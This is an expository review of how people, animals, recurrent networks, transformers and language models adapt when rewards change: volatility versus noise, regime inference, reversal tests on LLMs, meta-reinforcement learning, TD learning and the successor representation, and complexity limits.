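Volatility and noise both produce surprising outcomes, but volatility calls for larger steps and noise for smaller ones, as in the Kalman filter. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, argue that both learners and experimenters can confuse the two. Most earlier models of human learning estimated only one of them and took the other as known.

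Suppose one machine's mean payoff moves by random steps with a standard deviation of 4, and its payoff noise has a standard deviation of 1. A second machine's mean never moves, and its noise has a standard deviation of 3. The root-mean-square difference between consecutive payoffs is about 4.2 points on both, so the machines look equally erratic. But the best constant step size is about 0.94 for the first and close to zero for the second.

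A learner can tell the two machines apart by the order of their payoffs. On the steady machine, an unusually high payoff tends to be followed by a drop, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. On the drifting machine, a rise tends to last, and the correlation is close to zero. The learner therefore has to look across several trials, because the size of a single surprise doesn't show which machine produced it.

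The standard reversal task is badly suited to telling change from noise. Its rewards are 0 or 1, so the payoff probability alone determines the noise, and an experimenter cannot vary the noise separately. Piray and Daw simulated a learner that cannot represent noise. It mistook noise for change and took larger steps when payoffs became noisier, although it should have taken smaller ones. Piray and Daw suggest that the abnormal responses to volatility reported in anxious people may instead reflect a problem with judging noise.

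Animal experiments suggest that the brain can distinguish change from noise. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone learned faster about a stronger shock if experimenters first left out the shock on a few trials. But when a cue brings a reward only half of the time from the start, animals are slower to stop responding once the rewards end than if the cue had always brought one. Although both histories contain surprises, Piray and Daw's model attributes the sudden omissions to change and the steady unreliability to noise, and it reproduces both results.

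Evidence from people is more divided. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning varied volatility and noise separately for 70 participants. Participants' step sizes rose with volatility but did not fall consistently with noise, and more noise raised them when volatility was low. A Bayesian learner with deliberately coarse representations of volatility and noise behaved similarly, so Pulcu and Browning conclude that people estimate noise, but imprecisely, and mistake some of it for change.

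Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found the expected response to both volatility and noise. Their 2,532 participants moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird, and they took larger steps when the bird moved more and smaller steps when the wind scattered the coins more. The cover story told participants that there were two separate causes, which may explain some of the difference from Pulcu and Browning's result. Still, 349 people clearly took larger steps when noise rose, and 315 clearly took smaller steps when volatility rose. Only 526 met the study's strict definition of responding correctly to both.

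### Recognising a regime instead of relearning

A learner that has seen both arrangements of the task can remember that A is good in one and B is good in the other. After a swap, it only needs to work out which arrangement currently holds, without relearning any values.

Let p be the learner's probability that the option it is choosing is the good one. In the 80/20 task, a miss is four times as likely from the bad option, so it divides the odds p/(1 − p) by 4, and a win multiplies them by 4. If the learner also assumes a 5% chance of a swap before the next trial, it then sets

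p ← 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

After a long run of wins, p settles at about 0.93. One miss lowers it to 0.75, so the learner stays. A second miss lowers it to 0.44, and the learner switches. If a win follows the first miss instead, p recovers to 0.88. With an assumed swap chance of 1%, the learner switches only after three misses in a row. The value learner above needed 14 misses with a step size of 0.1. After trying B, it would still have had to raise B's estimate from 0.2, whereas the regime learner already has the right payoff rate for B.

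Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2006), in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Abstract State-Based Inference*, compared the two accounts in 16 people in a brain scanner. The good option won 25 cents 70% of the time and otherwise lost 25 cents, while the bad one won 40% of the time. Once a participant had chosen the good option four times in a row, the options had a 25% chance of swapping on each further trial. Each outcome is weaker evidence here than in the 80/20 task, since a loss only halves the odds that the chosen option is the good one.

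Their regime model predicted people's choices better than the best of several value-learning models (p < 10⁻⁷), even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. But participants knew that swaps would occur and had practised the task until they had handled several. So the result shows that people use regimes they have been taught to expect, but it provides little evidence about how people would discover regimes themselves.

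In simple value learning, the value of the option a person does not try stays the same. In the regime model, every outcome changes the estimates for both options, because a 3/4 chance that the chosen option is good means a 1/4 chance that the other one is. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in decisions, matched the regime model better.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A value learner can also move both estimates by treating the untried option as having had the opposite outcome, and *Anodal tDCS over the medial prefrontal cortex enhances behavioral adaptation after punishments during reversal learning* describes such inference as an extension of ordinary reinforcement learning. Moving both estimates shows that people use the link between the options, but they could do that without storing two regimes.

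Early experiments reviewed in *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* found that macaques corrected their choices faster as the number of reversals grew. A learner with a fixed step size would take about as long at the tenth reversal as at the first. A value learner that raises its step size in volatile conditions, as Behrens and colleagues' participants did, would speed up, but so would a regime learner, so faster switching alone cannot distinguish them. When rewards are noisy, the value learner's larger steps also make it switch more often after chance misses. The regime learner need not do so, because it gets faster by knowing what the alternative looks like.

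After experimenters destroyed the orbitofrontal cortex (a region just above the eyes) in macaques, the animals took much longer to switch choices when the rewards swapped, and they hardly improved with practice. *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Map of Task Space* explains such deficits with a model in which healthy animals treat the last choice and its outcome as part of the current situation. If rewards are certain, the learner can store the rule "after choosing left and getting nothing, choose right". This rule holds before and after every swap, so the stored values stay correct. In the model, damaged animals can use only what they see, and the screen looks the same before and after a swap, so they have to relearn the values each time.

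More recently, *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit for flexible task control in macaques* reported evidence that the monkey brain tracks both the values of choices and switches between hidden regimes. Hippocampal signals continually followed the probability of a switch. Disrupting any of three connected regions with ultrasound impaired the monkeys' reversal performance, and the impairment differed by region.

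Inferring the regime works only if the current regime is one the learner considers possible. If the payoff probability of both options fell to 20%, the two-regime learner would treat each short run of misses as a swap and keep switching between the options indefinitely, expecting an 80% chance of payoff each time. A value learner is slower, but its estimates would settle near the correct value of 0.2 for both options.

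### Reversal tests on language models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave the task to three language models, with 200 runs of 250 trials per model and condition. The prompt said that the better option might change several times and listed all earlier choices and outcomes. The task had two 80/20 regimes and a third in which both options won half the time. A regime ended when seven of the model's last ten choices matched a target option, or after 16 trials. In the fixed condition the regimes followed a set cycle, and in the random condition the next regime was one of the other two, chosen with equal probability.

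The table gives the probability of switching after a loss, the average number of consecutive choices of the old option (perseveration), and the number of wins. The human figures come from earlier data.

| | Condition | Switches after a loss | Perseveration, in trials | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
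| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models almost always repeated a choice that had just won, but they switched after losses much less than people did. A low rate of switching after a loss can be reasonable, since most losses from the better option are noise. The long perseveration is better evidence of rigidity, and here DeepSeek-V3.2 stands out. A value-learning model fitted with separate step sizes for wins and losses gave a loss step size of about 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.11–0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.26 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.76 for people. Wang and colleagues caution that a high fitted step size may instead reflect sudden recognition of a change, which the regime account would predict for people.

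Total wins distinguish the models less well than they seem to. In each regime the two options' winning probabilities add up to 1, so a learner that tossed a coin would average 125 wins. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than that in the fixed condition, and people beat it by only 12. The better option changes soon after the learner finds it, but a learner that fails to switch can stay with the worse option for 16 trials, which is how DeepSeek-V3.2 could fall so far below chance.

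Wang and colleagues also report that random changes made the models persevere more but lose less after a change, and they suggest that the models treat unpredictability as a reason to stick with their choice. The scoring may explain some of this. In the random condition, a regime with two equal options can be followed by one in which the previously best option is best again. By the printed definition, a model that correctly stayed with that option would count as persevering, and a quarter of the regimes scored for perseveration would be of this kind. The perseveration averages for DeepSeek-V3.2 also exceed the 16-trial limit on a regime, so the count must continue into the next regime, where the old option may be better again.

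Two more papers found perseveration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce human choices in psychology experiments, on a single reversal at trial 50. Centaur's shift away from the old option was weak and varied widely between runs, and in some runs it repeated one choice throughout. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without notice. The language model consistently made more perseverative errors than other errors, so it was better at following a rule than at dropping one. Each prompt in Wang and colleagues' test contained the whole history, so those models had evidence of the change but gave it too little weight.

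### When the reward follows the choice at once

In all these tasks, the changed reward comes directly after the choice, so the first prediction error after a swap is for the option whose value is wrong. The score measures how soon the learner acts on that error without also acting on noise, but not how soon it corrects other stored values that depend on the same reward. In the earlier example of the key and the emptied chest, an agent that is very good at switching between two chests could still keep picking up the key.

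## Recurrent networks that learn to track changing rewards

In the methods described so far, a person writes the rule that updates the estimates, though an algorithm may tune some of its settings. In meta-reinforcement learning, training produces the rule itself. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) proposed very similar versions of this idea in the same month. Both train a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each step depends partly on its activity at the previous step.

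Each training episode presents a new bandit problem, such as two arms with unknown reward probabilities, and the network's activity is reset. At every step the network receives its last action and the resulting reward, and it outputs a probability for each arm. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to increase the total reward per episode. No single arm is best in all the problems, so training favours weights that make the next choice depend on earlier rewards. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network on new problems. In Duan and colleagues' version, each problem lasts several episodes and the activity carries over between them.

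### A learning rule made of activity

Frozen weights cannot store anything about a new problem, so any improvement during the problem has to come from changes in the network's activity. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, their networks performed at chance level on the bandit tasks.

The constant-step average shows how fixed weights can produce learning. Its update can also take the form

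h ← (1 − α)h + αr,

where h is the estimate and r the reward. A single recurrent unit computes this if its connection to itself has weight 1 − α and its connection from the reward input has weight α. Both weights stay the same while the unit's activity, h, rises and falls with the rewards. If rewards change often in the training problems, a smaller weight on the old activity earns more, and training moves the weight in that direction.

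Wang and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which can forget at different speeds at different times. Each unit stores a quantity c and updates it by

c ← f · c + i · (new input).

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate acts as a forgetting factor, but the network recomputes it at every step by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and recent activity and squashing the result into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 2.2 gives f = 0.9, which halves the stored quantity in about seven steps. If other units become active after a run of surprising rewards and lower the sum to 0, f falls to 0.5 and the stored quantity halves at every step.

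Training therefore determines how a network's speed of forgetting at any moment depends on recent history. This description is simplified, because a trained network may spread its estimates over many units.

### Bandits with fixed rewards

Wang and colleagues first trained networks of 48 LSTM units on two-armed problems with rewards of 0 or 1. The two reward probabilities were independent and could take any value between 0 and 1. They trained the networks for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls and tested them on 300 new problems. The networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index, a score for each arm that gives optimal play when reward probabilities never change, the distribution of problems is known and later rewards count for less. These results are averages for the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they reflect the method's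 performance when well tuned.

Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. They tuned the competing algorithms for each case and gave the Bayesian ones, including Thompson sampling, the true distribution of problems. Here are some of the average total rewards over 1,000 problems:

| Arms | Pulls | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
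| 10 | 100 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did as well as the best algorithms on short problems but about 5% worse than the Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The training algorithm, rather than the network's capacity, seems to have caused this gap, because the same kind of network matched the index's performance when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy the index's choices.

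A trained network can also exploit regularities that general algorithms ignore. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the player has five pulls and eleven arms. One of the first ten arms always pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. The networks learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for searching through the ten arms without this clue.

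### Larger steps when rewards change faster

The researchers also tested the 2016 networks on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities changed during an episode. The two probabilities always added up to 1, and they jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others, so the network had to infer the rate of change from its rewards. It achieved lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a constant-step rule with the best single step size, 0.5. The constant-step rule is the most informative of these comparisons, because the version of UCB tested had no forgetting and Thompson sampling assumed the same amount of drift in every episode. The researchers did not test D-UCB or a change detector.

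They then fitted constant-step models to the network's choices in blocks of ten episodes. A model whose step size could differ between blocks fitted better than one with a single step size, and the fitted step size was larger when rewards changed often. As a check, they ran the same analysis on choices made by the constant-step rule and found no such difference.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained similar networks for 40,000 episodes of 200 trials on a version of a task from Behrens and colleagues, who had found that people take larger steps when payoffs are volatile. Each of the 400 test episodes had 100 stable trials, with reward probabilities fixed at 75% and 25%, and 100 volatile trials, in which the probabilities swapped between 80% and 20% every 25 trials. Either half could come first. The fitted step sizes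 were larger in the volatile half. The activity of 37% of the units also tracked whether the current period was volatile, although this correlation does not prove that those units controlled the step size.

The algorithm that trained the weights had a step size of 0.00005, and Wang and colleagues stress that the fitted step sizes were orders of magnitude larger. The training step size scales changes in connection weights, while the fitted ones scale changes in an estimated reward probability, so they are not strictly comparable. But the weights did not change during the test, so the fast adjustment must have come from the network's activity.

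### Slow learning in synapses, fast learning in activity

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain works in a similar way. In this theory, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and activity in the trained circuit does the fast learning. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this idea in mice by separately interfering with synaptic change and with activity.

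The mice chose between a left and a right water spout. In each trial, a reward became available with probability 0.6 at one spout and 0.1 at the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. These probabilities changed without a signal every 60 to 80 trials, and an available reward stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to follow recent rewards more closely. Recurrent networks whose weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials learned to do the same. These networks had units without gates, so their memory of past rewards depended entirely on the connections between units.

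The researchers blocked synaptic change with a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. They switched it on in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, in 30 consecutive sessions. Five treated mice and five controls performed alike for the first five days, but the treated mice then learned more slowly. In another five mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment on alternate days had no detectable effect on their choices. Trained mice therefore did not seem to need this kind of synaptic change to adjust from trial to trial. However, a test on five mice could have missed a small effect, and the inhibitor leaves some other forms of synaptic change intact.

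Silencing the region's activity in trained mice had a different effect. Hattori and colleagues did this in about 13% of trials, chosen at random. In those trials, the mice almost stopped basing their choices on past rewards and relied more on a bias towards one side. The influence of past rewards largely returned in the following trials. Silencing should have erased the record of those rewards if it existed only in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, so other regions probably help to store the values, as Hattori and colleagues also suggest. The experiment therefore supports a division between slow synaptic learning and fast learning in activity, but it does not show that all of the fast learning happens in one region.

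### What the network has not seen

A trained network needs no forgetting factor, window or number of breakpoints as input. Its assumptions about change come from the training problems, so the designer has to choose those problems well.

Wang and colleagues showed in 2016 that this choice matters even when reward probabilities stay fixed. They trained networks on five families of two-armed problems and tested each network on all five. In four families the arms were linked, with reward probabilities that added up to 1, and in the fifth they were independent. Training on any of the four linked families worsened performance on independent arms. A network trained on linked arms can treat a loss on one arm as evidence that the other is better. If both arms rarely give rewards, it may keep switching between them, as the two-regime learner in the previous section would.

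Networks trained on easy problems, with reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, did about as well on hard problems, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, as networks trained on the hard ones. Training on hard problems transferred poorly to the other linked families.

The speed of change should matter in the same way. If rewards never change in training, the best estimate weights all past rewards equally, so training does not favor forgetting. After a breakpoint, the network might adapt as slowly as a sample average. The 2018 test used an unfamiliar rate of change, with swaps every 25 trials on average, compared with every five in the volatile training periods. But those training periods also had no noise, because one arm always gave a reward and the other never did. A network could therefore use noise as a sign that conditions were stable, which would not work in general. Wang and colleagues report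 qualitatively similar results from training without this link between noise and stability.

The weights can also encode anything that stays the same throughout training. In the two-step task, a first choice leads to one of two places, and the reward depends on the place. In the 2018 version, each first choice led to its usual place 80% of the time and to the other place otherwise. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities could swap during an episode. If a first choice led to its less usual place and the network received a reward there, the network should switch, because repeating the choice would usually lead to the other place. The networks did this, and their prediction errors closely matched those of an algorithm that plans ahead.

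The network can therefore quickly revise the value of a first choice when the reward it leads to changes. But the routes were the same in every training episode, so the test does not show how the network would respond if they changed. The network may not plan at all, because a learned habit of linking each outcome to the better next choice would produce the same behaviour.

Training sometimes fails to produce a network that learns quickly. In another of the 2016 tasks, the network saw two unfamiliar images, one of which was rewarded throughout the episode, so one trial was enough to identify it. With the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the highest possible performance, and a simpler network did so in 26%.

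### Transformers that read the whole history

A recurrent network has to compress the past into its current activity. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can receive the list of past actions and rewards, called its context, at every step. Adapting to this list with frozen weights is called in-context reinforcement learning. A transformer computes an attention score for each earlier entry, which sets how much that entry affects the output. It can forget old rewards by giving them low scores, and if it gave a score of zero to everything older than τ rounds, it would act as a sliding window. It could also raise the scores of old rewards when an earlier regime returns, if they are still in the context.

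Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that more context usually provides more evidence while the task stays fixed, but some of that context becomes misleading when the task changes. They argue that success on new tasks, the usual test in this field, does not show that a model can recover from a change during a task. They recommend measuring dynamic regret, recovery after a shift and sensitivity to outdated context.

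Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, explain theoretically how a transformer could track change. They train it to predict the actions of an expert algorithm, MASTER, which runs copies of a learner on randomly scheduled windows and restarts after detecting a change. In their proof, one part of the transformer uses randomness extracted from the data to hide entries outside the scheduled windows, and another sets stored quantities to zero when a test detects a change. They prove that, for any chosen ε, some setting of the weights makes the log-probability of every action differ from the expert's by less than ε.

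The transformer's regret then has three parts, up to logarithmic factors. The first comes from having only N training runs, the second comes from imperfect imitation, and the third is the expert's own regret over T rounds, with the bound claimed for MASTER. Chen and colleagues conclude that if N is at least of order T³ log T and ε is at most 1/T³, the expert's regret dominates, so the transformer's regret is as low as possible up to logarithmic factors.

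### Whether the MASTER dispute matters

The regret bound for the expert, MASTER, comes from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, and Gerogiannis and colleagues dispute its proof. Their objection does not affect the imitation theorem, which compares action probabilities and, as stated, does not depend on how well MASTER performs. A transformer can therefore still do nearly as well as MASTER, but if MASTER's bound lacks a valid proof, so does the claim that the transformer reaches optimal regret.

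Imitating a different expert might repair the claim. Chen and colleagues say their construction extends to many window and restart methods. For plain bandits, AdSwitch would be a good candidate because it has a regret guarantee, but someone would have to show that a transformer can imitate it.

MASTER's large thresholds are a more serious practical problem, since a perfect imitation would reproduce them. MASTER's test for improved arms needs at least 1.24 billion rounds in bandit problems, and Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum for multi-step problems with a finite table of states at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes. In shorter runs, a transformer that copied MASTER exactly would reproduce its random scheduling but would never detect a change. With 1.24 billion rounds, T³ log T is about 4 × 10²⁸, so it would be infeasible to collect the training data that the theorem calls for.

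For 200 rounds, T³ log T is about 42 million training runs, and the proof allows for layers of about 12 billion hidden units, ignoring unknown constant factors in both cases. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily meet such conditions, but no existing model has layers nearly that wide. These sizes are sufficient for the proof and may be far larger than necessary.

The experiments used a 16-layer GPT-2 model, trained on 100,000 samples for each type of environment, on a linear bandit with ten actions and 32 features. In one setting, a cosine wave multiplied all rewards, so the best action became the worst whenever the wave changed sign. Training cycles lasted between 50 and 200 rounds. The tests used cycles of about 56 rounds and 40 rounds, the second shorter than any in training. The transformer performed about as well as LinUCB (a UCB rule for linear bandits), Thompson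 sampling and the versions of MASTER built on them, and sometimes better.

This is a modest extrapolation, since the test waves were 25% faster than the fastest in training. MASTER was also a weak competitor, because its detector cannot signal a change in a run of 200 rounds. In another test, which lasted 1,000 rounds, rewards rose from the range 0–1 to the range 3–4 during two short periods. If that increase preserved the ranking of the actions, as the description suggests, a learner could ignore the change and still choose well. Neither test included D-UCB, SW-UCB or a method with a working change detector.

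### Language models and habits from training

Language models learn mostly from text, so their assumptions about a bandit problem can come from the words that describe it. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested this using three arms with fixed, noise-free rewards, a task in which ordinary bandit algorithms find the best arm within a few rounds. Changing only the names of the arms could move a model from nearly the best possible performance to nearly the worst. A model's associations with the names help when the names are a good guide to the rewards, and the paper notes that these associations may be the reason for using a language model at all. But an evaluation with helpful names can hide a model's failure to learn from rewards.

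Training a language model on bandit problems can improve its results but leave it poorly prepared for changing rewards. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) rewarded models for imitating a UCB rule. The trained models often beat the rule, partly because they could stop trying an arm after a few poor rewards. That saves pulls when rewards are fixed, but the model would miss any later improvement in the abandoned arm.

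*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested whether language models abandon a goal that is no longer the best choice. Players filled nets with animals by accepting offers of different amounts of each kind. People are known to stick with their current goal long after a better one appears, and GPT-5 did so even more. When it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it filled fewer nets because it switched too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur also filled fewer nets than people, and they were worse at picking the best alternative when they switched.

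## When the reward changes several steps away

A learner can notice that a reward is gone and still pursue the things it once needed to get that reward. When several steps separate the choice from the reward, the first bad result may lower only the value of the last step. The learner then has to update the values of earlier steps from those of later ones.

### A key, a door and a chest

Suppose an agent picks up a key, opens a door and finds a chest behind it. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no discounting, so after many episodes the agent stores a value of 1 for both holding the key and standing at the door. Then someone empties the chest. The agent keeps making one trip per episode and updates its values by TD learning with a step size of 0.1.

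Write K for the key's value and D for the door's. On each trip, the agent first moves K towards the current D, and then moves D towards the reward, which is now 0:

K ← K + 0.1(D − K)

D ← D + 0.1(0 − D).

The door's value therefore loses a tenth of itself on every trip and is 0.9ⁿ after n trips. The key's value keeps nine tenths of itself and gains a tenth of the door's old value, which works out as

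0.9ⁿ(1 + n/9).

| Trips since the change | Value of the door | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The door's value falls below one half after seven trips and the key's after 17. The earlier example of a key and a chest, with a discount factor of 0.9, follows the same pattern. Discounting multiplies the key's value by 0.9 throughout, so it does not change how many trips the value takes to halve.

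Each further step adds about ten trips. In a chain of ten subgoals, the first one's value takes 97 trips to fall below one half. After n trips, the value of a subgoal with j others between it and the reward equals the probability of at most j successes in n tries, each with a 10% chance of success. Gradual change causes the same kind of delay. If the chest's reward falls by δ per trip, the door's value eventually trails the reward by δ/α, as in a bandit, and the key's value by 2δ/α.

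A larger step size shortens the delay but can't remove it. With a step size of 0.5, the door's value takes two trips and the key's takes four. Even with a step size of 1, which sets each value to the latest target, the key's value does not change until the second trip.

The agent loses reward during this delay. Suppose it could instead take an option that always gives 0.6. In the bandit example, a learner with a step size of 0.1 left the worthless arm after five pulls. Here it makes 14 trips before the key's value drops below 0.6, so it loses 8.4 in reward instead of 3. If it can turn back at the door and take the other option, it will do so from the sixth trip onwards, but it will still pick up the key first.

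### Sending the change back faster

With eligibility traces and a trace parameter of λ, the key's value after n trips is

0.9ⁿ(1 + (1 − λ)n/9).

With λ = 0.9 it falls below one half after eight trips. With λ = 1 it falls exactly as fast as the door's value, because the agent then updates every state from the total reward that followed. But each update also includes more of the noise from later rewards.

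An agent can also replay remembered steps between trips. If it replays the step from the key to the door ten times after each trip, the key's value falls below one half after eight trips. But replaying memories of the full chest would push the door's value back up.

Traces only help with states that the agent visited on the same trip. Suppose ten different keys open the same door, all with a stored value of 1, and the agent's other option gives 0.5. Each update can lower a key's value by at most a tenth of its current value, so each key needs at least seven trips of its own. The agent needs at least 70 trips to give up on all ten keys, although the door's value is below 0.5 after seven.

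The successor representation avoids this by storing predictions of where the agent will go separately from the rewards it expects there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to Peter Dayan. For each state, the agent keeps a row of expected future visits to every other state, with later visits counting for less under discounting. The value of a state is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward expected there. *Reward Bases* writes this as V = Mr, where M holds the expected visits and r the rewards, and notes that all the values are trivial to recompute when r changes.

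In the example, the rows for the door and all ten keys each predict one visit to the chest. When the agent lowers its estimate of the chest's reward to 0.9, all eleven values fall to 0.9. They drop below one half after seven trips, whichever keys the agent used.

The advantage disappears when the route changes instead of the reward. Suppose the chest is still full, but the door now opens onto an empty room. The agent's estimate of the chest's reward is still correct, but its prediction that holding the key leads to the chest is out of date. If the agent learns its predictions by TD learning, they follow the same formulas as the values above, so the key's prediction takes 17 trips to halve.

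An agent that plans from a model can handle both changes. It stores the reward for each state and the probability of moving from each state to the next, and computes values from these, working back from the chest to the door to the key. These are the numbers of trips until the value of a key that the agent uses every time falls below one half, if all estimates have a step size of 0.1:

| Method | The chest is empty | The door leads elsewhere |
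|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 17 | 17 |
| TD learning with traces, λ = 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Successor representation | 7 | 17 |
| Planning from a model | 7 | 7 |

### Resetting only the chest's estimate

A change detector alone does not solve the problem. With the threshold used earlier, the GLR test signals at the third zero after a long run of ones, so it would signal on the third trip to the empty chest. Suppose the agent then resets its estimate of the chest's reward to 0. If it uses a successor representation or plans from a model, it computes the key's value from that estimate, so the key's value becomes 0 immediately.

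In a TD learner, the reset doesn't change the key's value. That value is stored separately, at 0.97 after three trips, with no record that it came from the chest. Resetting the door's value to 0 as well would still leave the key's value at 0.97, and it would then take seven more trips, ten in total, to fall below one half. If the agent stopped making the trip after the signal, the key's value would stay at 0.97.

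CUSUM-UCB can reset a single arm because the arms' values in a bandit don't depend on each other. In a multi-step problem, a reset has to cover every value that depended on the changed reward, but a TD learner doesn't store those dependencies. It has to either let the change spread through new experience or discard all its value estimates.

### What people do after a distant change

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested how well people revise a choice when something changes later in a sequence. In each of 20 games, 58 participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition the two final rewards had swapped, and in another the second picture of each sequence now led to the other sequence's third picture. Participants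 then said which of the two starting pictures they preferred. They had not seen either picture since the change, so a TD learner would have kept its old preference in both conditions. A planner would have revised its preference equally well in both, while a pure successor representation would have revised it only after the reward swap.

People changed their preference in both conditions, but more after the reward swap (p < 0.01). They were also slower to answer after the picture swap. Momennejad and colleagues attribute the results to a mixture of the successor representation and planning, and extra planning may explain the slower answers. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes, researchers had traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of planning, so earlier tests with only a reward change could not have distinguished planning from the successor representation.

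Another explanation is that people learn new rewards more easily than new routes. Momennejad and colleagues therefore added a condition to a second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle. Only the rewards changed, but the new best option lay on a route people had had little reason to take. A successor representation fails here for a different reason. It has learned to predict almost no visits to the newly rewarded room, so multiplying those visits by the new reward still gives a value near zero. In the key example, this would be like someone filling a chest behind a door the agent never opens. People in the second experiment again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

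In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) repeated the test online with 520 drinkers, half of them high-risk, who looked for cash in a virtual apartment or for their favourite drink in a virtual bar. A successor representation that predicts future visits as if the person moved at random seems to explain their choices best. Cached values, planning and a mixture of the two did not explain them. Unlike a representation built from the best route, this one still predicts some visits to neglected places. The high-risk drinkers used it as much as the others, but both groups seemed to rely more on cached values in the bar than in the apartment.

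The evidence for a successor representation in people is good but indirect. Musial and colleagues could not rule out that people instead plan ahead and learn rewards faster than routes. In their simulations, a successor-representation learner showed the expected pattern only if it discounted later steps strongly, and with weak discounting it failed after every kind of change. The safer conclusion is that people revise the value of early steps without repeating them, but do so less well when the route has changed.

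### How much computation one change can take

Planning from a model is easy in the chain because each step has only one sensible action. In a larger problem, one changed reward can alter which action is best in many other states. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) proved that no algorithm can always adjust to such changes with little computation.

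Papadimitriou and Peng study a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode that changes a little at a time. Each change affects one action in one state, either altering its reward or shifting some probability from one next state to another. After every change, the algorithm must report the approximate value of the starting state under the best policy. They show that, in the worst case, the average computing time per change must grow almost as fast as S × A × H. This holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy earns at least H/4 at some point or never more than H/100.

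The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm does substantially better once each condition in the formula can involve enough variables. Researchers widely accept it, but it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is also unproven.

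The main idea of the proof can be explained with a starting room that holds a million keys. Each key has its own list of chests and opens a door that leads to one of them at random. The room's value is the largest share of full chests on any list. Each time a few chests are emptied and others filled, the question is whether any of the million lists now contains all the full chests. An algorithm that could quickly update the room's value after each change could answer a long series of these questions faster than the hypothesis allows. The full construction gives the agent repeated tries, so a small difference between the lists becomes a large difference in value.

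The result concerns computing time rather than data, so it applies even to an agent with a perfect change detector, which learns exactly what has changed as soon as it happens. The successor representation's fast updates are consistent with the theorem because they only recompute what the old policy would earn under the new rewards. The theorem is about finding the best policy, which may require checking every alternative.

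Computing the solution from scratch takes time of about S × A × H if each action has only a few possible next states. Updating after a tiny change can therefore take nearly as long as starting again, and Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better. This is a worst-case result, and many real changes should take much less time. It also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state, though they conjecture that a similar result holds when a learner approximates values with a function.

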